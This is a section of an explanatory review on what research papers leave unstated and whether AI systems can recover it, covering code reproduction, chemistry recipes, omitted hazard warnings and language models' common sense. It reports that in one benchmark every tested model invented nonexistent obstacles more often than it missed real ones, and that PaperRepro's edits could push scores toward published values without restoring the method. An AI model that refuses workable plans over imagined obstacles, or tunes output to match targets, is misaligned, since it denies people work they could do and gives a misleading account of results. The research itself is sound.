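### Recovering missing steps from code

Machine learning papers leave out similar details, but a system can often look for them in published code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro that turns a paper into a working program. They define tacit knowledge by what an agent needs in order to work out each decision in the program:

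- R₀ is the paper alone.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites and their code.
- R₂ adds the output from running the new program.
- R₃ adds many other papers that use similar methods, with their code and the results of running it.

If φ is a decision and R ⊢ φ means that the agent can work it out from R, the tacit knowledge in a paper is

K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

In other words, it consists of every decision that the agent can't work out from the paper alone but can work out from all the resources together. Li and colleagues call a decision relational if the agent can work it out with R₁, somatic if it needs R₂ and collective if it needs R₃. The definition depends on the agent, so a model that already knows a field's habits has less to recover. It also excludes any decision that the agent can't work out even with R₃.

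PaperRepro takes the names of its categories from Collins but uses them somewhat differently. Collins's somatic knowledge is a skill of the body, which has little to do with a program's error log. PaperRepro also writes its collective knowledge down as text, whereas Collins reserves the term for knowledge that nobody yet knows how to put into words. By his definitions, most of what PaperRepro recovers would probably be relational.

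To recover relational knowledge, PaperRepro starts with the cited papers that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by relevance, and the system keeps a few with good average ranks, marking down any the reviewers disagree on. For each part of the method, it then decides whether to reuse code from a cited paper, adapt it or write new code. In the recommendation tasks, it reused 34.6% of the code in the first draft, adapted 37.2% and wrote 28.2% from scratch.

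To acquire somatic knowledge, the system runs its draft code, reads any error messages, compares its scores with the paper's, and edits the code. It repeats this until the scores are close enough or it runs out of attempts.

To gather collective knowledge, the system reproduces a training set of papers in advance, grouped by how similar their methods are. A language model looks for practices that recur in about half or more of a group's papers, and keeps those that also improve results on separate validation papers. For one task, the first practices it found were basic engineering rules, and later rounds added training tricks and general design advice.

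Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers, dating from 2025 onwards, about recommendation systems, time series and learning from graphs. They measured the gap between each reproduced result and the result from the official code:

gap = |official − reproduced| / max(official, reproduced) × 100%

If the official code scores 0.80 and the reproduction scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that does not run counts as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for AutoReproduce, an earlier system that also borrows from cited papers. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap was smallest for long-term forecasting (3.27%) and largest for detecting anomalies in time series (25.44%).

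Li and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without the analysis of cited papers' code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without habits shared across many papers | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without feedback from running the program | 49.55% | 52.33% |

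In PaperRepro, running the program and correcting it mattered most. Leaving out the analysis of cited code hurt the results least, possibly because the later steps can repair much of a poor first draft. Selecting the cited papers matters more than analyzing cited code because other parts of the system also rely on the selection, for instance to determine which group's shared habits to use.

PaperRepro has access to the published results while it edits, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the target out of their twelve routes. Some of PaperRepro's edits could therefore bring a score closer to the published one without restoring the original method. Expert ratings suggest that this doesn't fully explain PaperRepro's scores. Three specialists per task rated how faithful and complete the code was, giving PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23.

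A system that applies a published method to a new problem has no published result to aim for. Collins told Physics Today that he met a similar difficulty when he moved from studying lasers to studying gravitational waves. A working TEA laser was easy to recognise, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. But physicists disagreed about whether a working early gravitational-wave detector should detect anything.

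### Filling gaps with typical values

Rerunning a program is easy, but each attempt in a chemistry laboratory takes materials and time. One shortcut is to fill each gap in a method with whatever other papers usually report. Cruse, Baibakova and colleagues (2024), in *Text Mining the Literature to Inform Experiments and Rationalize Impurity Phase Formation*, tried this for thin films of bismuth ferrite (BiFeO₃), a material with possible uses in memory devices. Chemists make the films by spreading a solution of bismuth and iron salts on a surface and heating it. They want a pure film, but other compounds of the same elements often form too.

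Cruse and colleagues collected 331 procedures by hand from 177 articles. Many were incomplete, like the powder recipes that Sun and David studied. Nearly all the articles gave the ingredients and the final heating conditions, but 21% omitted the ratio of bismuth to iron, 31% the concentration of the solution, 39% the stirring time and 47% the stirring temperature.

They chose four papers that lacked details they considered vital and made nine attempts to reproduce the results. Human chemists did the work.

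| Paper | Missing details | What the chemists tried | Published film | Their film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stirring temperature | Typical value | Pure | Pure |
| B | Amount of citric acid, stirring temperature | Typical values | Pure | Pure |
| C | Concentration | Typical value | Impure | Pure |
| C | Concentration | Higher than typical | Impure | Pure |
| D | Concentration, bismuth-to-iron ratio, stirring conditions | Ratio of 0.90 | Pure | Not crystalline |
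| D | Same | Ratio of 1.00 | Pure | Impure |
| D | Same | Ratio of 1.05, the typical value | Pure | Pure |
| D | Same | Ratio of 1.05, hotter and longer stirring | Pure | Pure |
| D | Same | As above, with a higher concentration | Pure | Pure |

Five of the nine attempts gave the published result. Using typical values throughout reproduced the results of three of the four papers. The fourth was the only one that had reported an impure film. About 76% of the 331 published procedures gave a pure film, so typical values may tend to produce the typical outcome. A system that relied on typical values could reproduce most papers and still miss the unusual ones, although four papers are too few to say how often.

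Models that Cruse and colleagues trained on the 331 procedures had the same weakness. For one attempt at paper C, 97.5% of the models predicted a pure film, and for the other, all of them did. These predictions agreed with the new experiments but not with the published result. Cruse and colleagues suspect that the experiment in paper C used a lower concentration than usual.

Bismuth evaporates during heating, so chemists making BiFeO₃ usually add a little extra. A reader who did not know this might reasonably choose a bismuth-to-iron ratio of 1.00, because the formula has one bismuth atom for each iron atom. In Paper D, that ratio produced a film with an impurity, while 5% more bismuth produced a pure one. A specialist would find the need for extra bismuth obvious, and authors who leave out the ratio may be counting on that.

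In twelve further experiments, Cruse and colleagues tried combinations of conditions that were rare or absent in the literature. Two of the films were impure, with no clear pattern. One recipe with citric acid failed when the chemists stirred the solution at 60°C but worked at 40°C and 80°C. Cruse and colleagues suggest that conditions chemists don't usually record may be responsible. Typical values can't stand in for those conditions, because no paper reports them.

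### Precautions that papers leave out

Leaving a precaution out of a paper is more serious than leaving out a ratio, which may spoil a film, because whoever repeats the work, often a graduate student, can be injured. If an AI system plans an experiment from papers, the people who carry out the plan or work nearby are at risk.

Grabowski and Goode (2016), in *Safety Policies of Peer-Reviewed Journals*, searched the author guidelines of 726 chemistry journals for the words "caution", "hazard", "danger" and "safety". Only 59 (8%) contained any of them. They then searched 600 articles, 100 from each of six journals, for substances on lists of particularly hazardous chemicals. They found 107 mentions and one warning. One of their slides lists two warnings for a single journal, so the count could be as high as three.

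Articles that contained a safety word did not always give a useful warning. In the *Journal of Organic Chemistry*, 11 of the 100 articles contained one. Goode told Chemistry World that authors mostly used such words in other ways, such as to say that no precautions were necessary. In another journal, the only "caution" was advice to be careful when using the results.

The count does not show that the authors were careless, because chemists already know that hydrofluoric acid, one of the substances Goode named, is dangerous. The American Chemical Society's advice to authors, in ACS Axial's *Safety Information in Journal Articles Part 2*, notes that a research audience already knows certain standard safety procedures, while a teaching audience might benefit from more detail. Grice's principle applies here too, but with a greater risk if the author misjudges the reader.

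An AI system should not take a missing warning as a sign that a procedure is safe. Organic Syntheses, which publishes detailed procedures for making organic compounds, states that the absence of a caution about a specific chemical does not imply that there are no significant hazards.

Whether a model can supply the missing precautions depends on how well it recognises hazards. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, and none scored above 70% at identifying hazards, though newer models may do better. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and human experts did better than all of them.

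*LABSHIELD* found that models that did well on multiple-choice questions did not necessarily behave safely in laboratory tasks. A multiple-choice question points out the hazard, but a model following a paper that omits the warning has to notice the hazard itself. Models that were better at noticing hazards also made safer decisions. Models designed to control robots had no reliable advantage, which suggests that training for physical tasks is not enough on its own.

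These scores do not show that omissions in papers cause models' errors. The link is plausible, because a model trained on thousands of procedures without warnings may learn that such procedures need none. But models also learn from textbooks, safety manuals and accident reports, which state hazards plainly. Researchers could test the link by checking whether models miss more of the hazards that papers usually omit than of equally serious ones that papers usually mention.

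### What authors can change

Authors could close some of these gaps with little effort. Cruse and colleagues listed the minimum details a bismuth ferrite recipe should include: the ingredients and their amounts, the bismuth-to-iron ratio, the concentration, and the time and temperature for both stirring and final heating. A journal could make this a checklist for authors. Following it would have supplied every detail the chemists had to guess in their nine attempts, but not the conditions chemists don't usually record.

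A fixed list also has to be specific to a method. Stirring time is irrelevant in astronomy, where a checklist would need to cover the choice of stars and the corrections to the data. Rix and colleagues had already reported the 0.02 correction, but they would also have had to name the calculations that used it.

Shared code can settle such choices without a list. A script from Rix and colleagues would have followed one route instead of twelve. Code can also benefit papers other than the one it accompanies. In PaperRepro, more than 70% of first drafts in recommendation and time series came from the code of cited papers. But code records what the authors did without explaining why. Wang and colleagues note that AI systems don't automatically acquire an expert's judgement, even with the paper, data and code.

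For laboratory skills, Collins proposed that authors report how difficult the experiment was. They could say how many months and failed runs came before the first success, and how many runs they still need for a new sample. Someone trying to copy the work would then know how long to persist before doubting the result. An AI system could use the same figures to decide whether three failures are a reason for doubt. Collins acknowledged that, by current conventions, admitting this difficulty would look like weakness.

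Authors may not provide more information even when publishers ask for it. The six journals Grabowski and Goode examined allow a rough comparison between what publishers asked for and what authors wrote.

| Journal | What the journal or publisher asked for | Mentions of listed hazardous substances | Warnings about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Organic Chemistry* | Draw special attention to hazards and describe precautions | 19 | 0 |
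| *Tetrahedron* | Add the word "CAUTION" and a short description | 29 | 0 |
| *European Journal of Organic Chemistry* | Identify unusual hazards | 19 | 0 |
| *Organic and Biomolecular Chemistry* | Identify unusual hazards | 22 | 0 or 2 |
| *Organic Preparations and Procedures International* | Include all appropriate warnings | 8 or 9 | 1 |
| *Catalysis Letters* | Nothing | 0 or 9 | 0 |

Where two numbers appear, the researchers' slides and the report in Chemistry World differ. Some authors warned about other substances. *Tetrahedron* had two such warnings, and six articles in *Organic Preparations and Procedures International* contained the word "CAUTION" with a description. But even the journals with explicit instructions had almost no warnings about the listed substances. We can't tell from this study what effect the instructions had, because it covered only six journals and the researchers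 did not compare articles from before and after a journal introduced them.

Authors may omit hazard warnings partly because most of the publishers' ethics guidelines asked for "unusual" hazards and none defined the term. A chemist could reasonably decide that a notorious acid is not unusual and leave the warning out. Grabowski and Goode recommended asking instead whether a first-year graduate student repeating the experiment might fail to recognise the hazard. They also wanted reviewers to check that authors had noted all hazardous substances and procedures. Both changes would help AI systems as well as students, because authors would be writing for a reader with less background than a colleague.

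Some publishers have since tightened their rules. Chemjobber (2016), in *ACS Publications will have a safety requirement in 2017*, quotes an editorial by the chemist Carolyn Bertozzi announcing that all of the American Chemical Society's journals would require authors to emphasise "unexpected, new, and/or significant hazards". Under the word "significant", authors must also report familiar dangers, which they could skip when the word was "unusual". Since August 2017, every article in Organic Syntheses has had to begin its notes with a note on safety. The required text reminds readers to analyse the hazards before each reaction, but leaves much of that analysis to them.

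Grabowski and Goode made their count before these rules took effect. Repeating the count on articles published since 2017 would show whether authors now state more of the hazards.

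## Do language models already know what papers leave out?

A paper that omits the dangers of hydrofluoric acid does less harm if the AI system using it learned about those dangers in training. But language models learn from text, and the people who wrote that text also left out facts they considered obvious.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a model trained on enough varied text learns facts that people rarely state, because the text contains indirect evidence for them. For example, few writers state that people breathe, but many mention someone holding their breath. Others argue that a model of any size inherits the distortion of its text. Models are trained to give high probability to the words people actually wrote, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* points out that people are more likely to write about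 a person dying than a person breathing. More text would not correct this, because its writers had no reason to mention breathing either.

### Tests on small models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often events from blinking to being murdered happen in a person's lifetime. They compared these estimates with counts from Google's web sample and with the scores the models gave each verb in sentences such as "The person is ___."

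The models' scores were more realistic than the counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but less realistic for breathing and thinking. The models also exaggerated the frequency of dying even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT did so because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overrated newsworthy events such as being arrested.

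Overall, the models were further from reality than the counts. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match, and found 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. But they acknowledge that a model's score for a verb is not an estimate of how often people do something. A model that ranks "dies" above "breathes" after "The person" may be correctly predicting what a writer would put there.

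Colours allow a more direct test, because a model can name an object's usual colour without estimating any frequencies. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours, then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that could be almost any colour (such as shirts).

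Writers mention an object's colour less often when readers can guess it. In Google Books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for objects that typically have one colour, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. When writers do mention a colour, it is often an unusual one. "Green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

The models' answers matched the book counts more closely than the human ratings. For one-colour objects, the average correlation was 63 with the counts and 40 with the ratings, where 100 is a perfect match. Paik and colleagues concluded that text alone inherently limits what a model can learn. They also reported that one-colour objects were affected most, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation with human ratings was 40 for these objects and 43 for objects of any colour, a small gap given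 how widely the results varied from object to object.

Models that had also trained on images did better. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict colours from each model's internal representations. The correlation between its predictions and the human ratings was 0.64 when it used representations from CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and 0.55 when it used RoBERTa's.

### Larger models

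Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models up to several hundred times larger on the same objects. They used one prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with each object's name, and counted how often the model's top choice was the object's most typical colour. In the tests reported below for Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, the prompt began with five solved examples.

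| Source of the answer | Size (parameters) | All 521 objects | One-colour objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in Google Books | – | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% |

The largest models did best on the objects whose colour writers mention least. As PaLM grew, its correlation with human ratings rose from 53 to 66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 62 to 60. If larger models only copied their training text more faithfully, their correlation with the book counts should have risen. The comparison slightly favours the small models, because their scores, taken from Paik and colleagues, use the best of ten prompts for each object.

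Liu and colleagues could not tell how the large models had learned the colours. They compared the models with counts of neighbouring words in books, not in the models' training text. The models may have memorised longer passages that state an object's colour, or learned that words such as "most" signal the usual case.

The wording of the prompt probably matters too. Someone who begins a sentence with "It is known that most bananas have the color" will almost certainly finish it with "yellow", even though "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Reporting bias distorts how often people mention a fact much more than what they write when they do. A model could therefore inherit the distortion in its training text and still answer direct questions correctly.

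Today's models are far ahead of PaLM and GPT-3 and would presumably do better on colours. Later work also suggests that text carries a lot of information about ordinary objects. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) used models' internal representations to predict properties that people attribute to things, such as that a rose is red and smells sweet. Image models that had also learned from text did only slightly better than language-only models.

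Frequency still matters for less familiar facts. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared several measures of how popular a fact is and found that accuracy depended most on how often the subject of the question and the correct answer appear together in text. When models made up an answer, they tended to choose one more familiar than the correct one.

### What picture captions leave out

Colour may be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their study of models that learn from images and text, because colours combine with objects in a regular way. A model that has seen black shoes and brown horses can work out what a black horse looks like. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning "before" from one helps little with the other.

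Kamath and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would leave out:

- Position: "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance, and it is unclear whose left it means.
- Number: counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the difference.
- Absence: nobody captions a picture of a cat and a dog "there are no parrots".
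- Time: a caption of a boy throwing a ball doesn't add that the ball will then fall.

They tested models on each kind with multiple-choice captions, though some models gave the number of objects directly instead of choosing a caption. The tests used 412 photographs of two household objects, 507 pictures of two to ten things, 800 pictures with captions stating what an object is not, and 200 pictures from before or after an event. People found the tests trivial.

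| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
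| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored below chance on tests of absence because it ignored the word "not". It would tend to match a picture of a red car with "a car that is not red", since that caption contains the right colour.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helps by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which varied in size and were trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, fell steeply as training grew. On position and time, more training made no clear difference. On absence, the error rate stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Kamath and colleagues accept that these trends could break at much larger scales.

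They also tested a version of OpenCLIP whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse than the English-only version on three of the tests, and only slightly better on absence, with 15.5% against 11.5%. They concluded that speakers of every language leave out the same things. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single small model. The counting test also used pictures from the English-only version's training data, which may partly explain why that version scored 43.4% on counting and the translated one only 23.3%.

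Asking people for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues paid participants to caption the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the fourth asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
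| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for number and position) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for number and position) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues (asks for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People added little beyond what the instructions asked for. In a separate trial, captions of at least 50 words contained roughly twice as much information about position and number, but still none about absence or time.

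Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training set this way, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 existing examples, chosen so that 39% involved counting, the same share as in their participants' captions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%, so the counting examples account for a gain of 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 pictures. They report the original model's score as 48.9% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a point mean little. The experiment shows that this kind of model can learn from such examples, but the improvement is small and covers only one of the four kinds of information.

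### How far this applies to text

Most text-only models don't have the same gaps as models trained on captions. Ordinary prose is full of "not", "before" and "after", and it includes school textbooks and manuals whose writers had a reason to explain basic facts. Text models also have to predict every word, while OpenCLIP learns to pick the right caption for a picture out of a batch. It can usually do so from the main objects alone, so ignoring "not" does little harm to its performance on this task.

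The broader argument about scale does seem to apply to text. Collecting more writing of the same kind won't add facts that its writers have no reason to state. If a model trained on ten times as many cell biology papers, most of them would still omit the incubator's temperature. The model would be more likely to learn the usual 37°C from a textbook or laboratory manual. The colour results don't contradict this, since PaLM and GPT-3 had trained on text of many kinds.

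Text written by models is not a simple remedy. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was instructed to mention numbers and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the data, but Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 6.0% of the data correctly counted something visible. Many of the other uses of number words were errors. Common-sense databases generated by language models could have similar problems.

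### Whose common sense?

These tests assume that everyone agrees on the answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting question that assumption for common sense in general, citing audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers marked correct in common-sense tests.

Instead of using an answer key, they compared models with 2,046 people, who rated 4,407 statements. About 23 people rated each statement. They answered two questions: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers calculated two scores for each person and model. Consensus is the share of statements on which the respondent's own view matches the majority's. Awareness is the share on which the respondent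 correctly predicts the majority view. The overall score combines them:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Within model families, a model ten times larger scored 8.6 points higher (95% interval 3.4 to 13.4), which again suggests that scale helps. But scores were not significantly correlated with how much users liked a model (r = 0.22, p = 0.31), and some small open models outscored Claude 3 Opus.

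A model can score low without lacking knowledge. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing with the statement about showing up, though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. People can differ like this over proverbs and opinions, but few would dispute that a solid object keeps its shape. Where people do differ about what is obvious, authors will differ about what they can leave out of a paper, and a model that shares the majority's assumptions will sometimes fill a gap with something the author did not believe.

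### Specialist background

Scientific background knowledge is easier to check, because a textbook or a specialist can usually settle the answer. Language models have learned some of it. For example, Ai and colleagues dropped expert claims that a small language model got right without searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually abstained on the remaining claims about nuclear states and planets when it had no papers.

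These were specialised claims, though, not the basic knowledge that specialists take for granted. A test of that knowledge might ask at what temperature biologists usually grow mammalian cells, or why chemists add extra bismuth to a bismuth ferrite film. It could include both facts that textbooks state and facts that people learn only in the laboratory. The results in *Popular but Wrong* suggest that models would do better on the textbook facts, because the relevant terms appear together more often.

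### Using a fact without being asked

A system that follows a paper has to bring up the right background fact without being asked, not just answer questions about it. In February 2026, social media users shared a question that tests this: should someone who wants to wash their car, and lives 50 metres from a car wash, walk there or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although they would surely have known that the car has to be there.

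For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Each question includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Models did worse on questions with more numbers.

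These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model got wrong. Both leading models date from April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. To check, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the answers were right. But a model that had noticed the problem clearly had the relevant knowledge already. These cases made up 13.2% of the questions for Claude Opus 4.6. In another 41.1%, it completed the task without raising any problem, and Wu and colleagues did not ask about the fact separately. Their explanation is probably right for most of these cases too, since the facts are so basic, but the experiment did not test it.

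Telling a model to first check whether a task is possible raised its score considerably. But every question in the set contains an impossible plan, so the test can't show whether the same instruction makes models object to plans that would work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test that can. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes an unstated obstacle, because the couch is too heavy to carry. A model that takes the obstacle into account should change its answer. Li and colleagues subtracted how often a model acted as if the obstacle existed when it did not from how often it did so when it did:

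selectivity = P(act on the obstacle | present) − P(act on the obstacle | absent)

A perfect score is 1. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0, even though it would get every scenario with an obstacle right.

| | Acted on the obstacle when present | Acted on it when absent | Selectivity (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
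| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, so the human scores are somewhat inflated. All ten models they tested invented obstacles more often than they missed real ones. The models missed real obstacles mostly when the task required an object to be in a particular place. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

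A separate experiment with seven open models suggests how the error arises. Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both. Needing the car at the car wash lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount, without ruling out walking. At short distances, six of the seven models still favoured walking to the car wash.

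Instructions to reason step by step, list the necessary conditions or break down the goal rarely helped. Of 12 combinations of instruction and model, only one improved selectivity significantly, by 0.04. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 invent more obstacles. Stating the missing fact helped the models that tended to overlook it, and the three that gained most improved their scores by 0.11 to 0.16.

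Prompt length may also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials when a short prompt structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were placed in two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The result covers only one question and one model, but it may apply to systems that work from papers, because their prompts are also long and full of instructions and retrieved passages.

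The same problem occurs in research tasks. The astronomy agents failed to apply a correction they had read about, and models that did well on the hazard questions in *LABSHIELD* did not always act safely. In both cases, testing the models only with direct questions would have made them look more reliable than they were in the task.

### When a paper seems to contradict the fact

A system also has to decide when to keep a background fact that a retrieved paper appears to contradict. It might wrongly drop a well-supported fact because of a misleading paper, for instance by concluding from the joke trial that parachutes don't work, or wrongly keep the usual fact when the paper reports a real exception. Authors often publish a result because it is an exception, so a system that made the second mistake would miss much of what is new in the papers it uses.

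In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), language models' forecasts became less accurate as the models received more news. One set of instructions warned the models that news coverage of a possible event does not make it likely, and told them to give weight to how often such events happen.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested whether models report what they see in pictures that contradict common sense. Most models correctly identified the objects' colours only about 30% of the time. Naming a colour is normally easy, so the low scores suggest that the models often gave the typical colour instead of the one shown.

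None of these experiments tested models on research papers that seem to contradict a background fact. A test could use the paired design of Li and colleagues. One version of each paper would report a genuine exception, such as a mouse strain born without a spleen. The other would only appear to report one, for example by listing "spleen: none" in a table of organs with tumours, meaning that the spleen had no tumours. A model that always took the paper at face value would succeed only on the first version, and one that always relied on its memory would succeed only on the second.

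## Can unstated facts be inferred from what is written?

A system may be able to infer an unstated fact from the text, because writers often reveal what they take for granted. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" assumes readers expect a dropped glass to break, though few people say so directly. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that extraction programs focus on sentences like this.

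### Sentences that reveal an assumption

They described four useful constructions. The everyday examples in the table are theirs, and the research examples show how the same constructions could appear in a paper.

| Construction | Everyday example | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition: the sentence makes sense only if something else is true | "Both my legs hurt." → People normally have two legs. | "We removed the spleens of 12 mice." → Mice have spleens. |
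| Disconfirmed expectation: something did not turn out as usual | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." → A dropped glass often breaks. | "The cells had no serum for two days but kept dividing." → Cells without serum usually stop dividing. |
| Denial: the writer reports that something is absent | "The tree had no branches." → Trees usually have branches. | "We did not shake the flasks." → Researchers usually shake them. |
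| Passing reference: a detail that identifies someone or something | "the man I met yesterday" → A person may meet a man. | "the nurse who weighed the patients" → Nurses may weigh patients. |

Some of these conclusions are much weaker than others. The sentence about legs supports a claim about nearly everyone, while the mention of a man met yesterday shows only that such meetings happen. Passing references also keep some of the reporting bias, since people write "plane that crashed" far more often than "plane that landed".

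Denials and disconfirmed expectations could be especially useful in methods sections. Most of the 688 cell culture papers in the earlier survey did not give the incubator's settings. But an author who writes "we grew the cells at 33°C instead of the usual 37°C" states the convention that the others left out. Papers that depart from a convention may therefore be the best place to find it stated.

### From one sentence to a general rule

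Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, wrote a program that turns such sentences into if-then rules. It searches sentences already parsed into their grammatical parts for eight hand-written patterns built around cues such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". It then removes details and replaces names with general terms. For example, a sentence about two boys who took a different route the next day becomes "People chose another way home, hoping to escape the attackers."

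Finally, the program rewrites the sentence as a rule. If the cue signals that an expectation was not met, the program negates the second half. For example, from a sentence about a ship that weighed anchor and ran out its guns but did not fire, it produces the rule that a ship may fire a shot if it weighs anchor and runs out its guns.

Reversing the second half can go wrong because "but" can also contrast a good quality with a bad one. Reversing "He is very clever but eccentric" would suggest that clever men tend not to be eccentric. To avoid this, the program looks up both adjectives in a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative. If one is positive and the other negative, it does not reverse the second half. It cannot make this check for whole clauses.

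Two judges rated 100 rules that the program had learned from personal stories on blogs, on a scale from 1 (a plausible and useful general claim) to 5 (not one). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45. Both judges gave a 1 to "If a pain is great, it may not be manageable." One bad rule, that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, was true only in the original story.

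The judges' ratings correlated at only 0.55. Gordon and Schubert suspected that the judges were tempted to fill in whatever a loosely worded rule left out. The word "may" also makes a rule easy to accept, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often the rules hold.

A second program estimated how often things happen, which raw counts get badly wrong. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), Gordon and Schubert started from sentences such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days." Nobody would bother to write that Bob hasn't slept in two hours, so the sentence suggests that people normally sleep at least daily. The program combined three kinds of evidence:

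- A complaint about a gap, like the one about Bob, suggests that the event normally happens at least that often.
- A mention of the last or next time, such as going to the dentist next month, suggests that it happens at most about that often.
- Words such as "daily" or "every week" give the frequency directly, though writers may be exaggerating.

The program chose a frequency between hourly and yearly for each event, using rules that discounted claims such as not having slept in years. Two judges gave 200 of its estimates average ratings of 2.45 and 2.46, where 1 is the best score. When the program labelled every event "daily" instead, the judges gave 100 of those claims average ratings of 3.06 and 3.51. Part of this difference may come from the choice of events, because the "daily" claims included events that don't happen regularly.

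The program gave a frequency only to events it had classified as regular, based on phrases such as "every week". Among 100 events it had classified as not regular, the judges thought 30 could reasonably be regular. The program may have found too few sentences about these events, in which case reporting bias affects this method too.

### Correcting for what writers leave out

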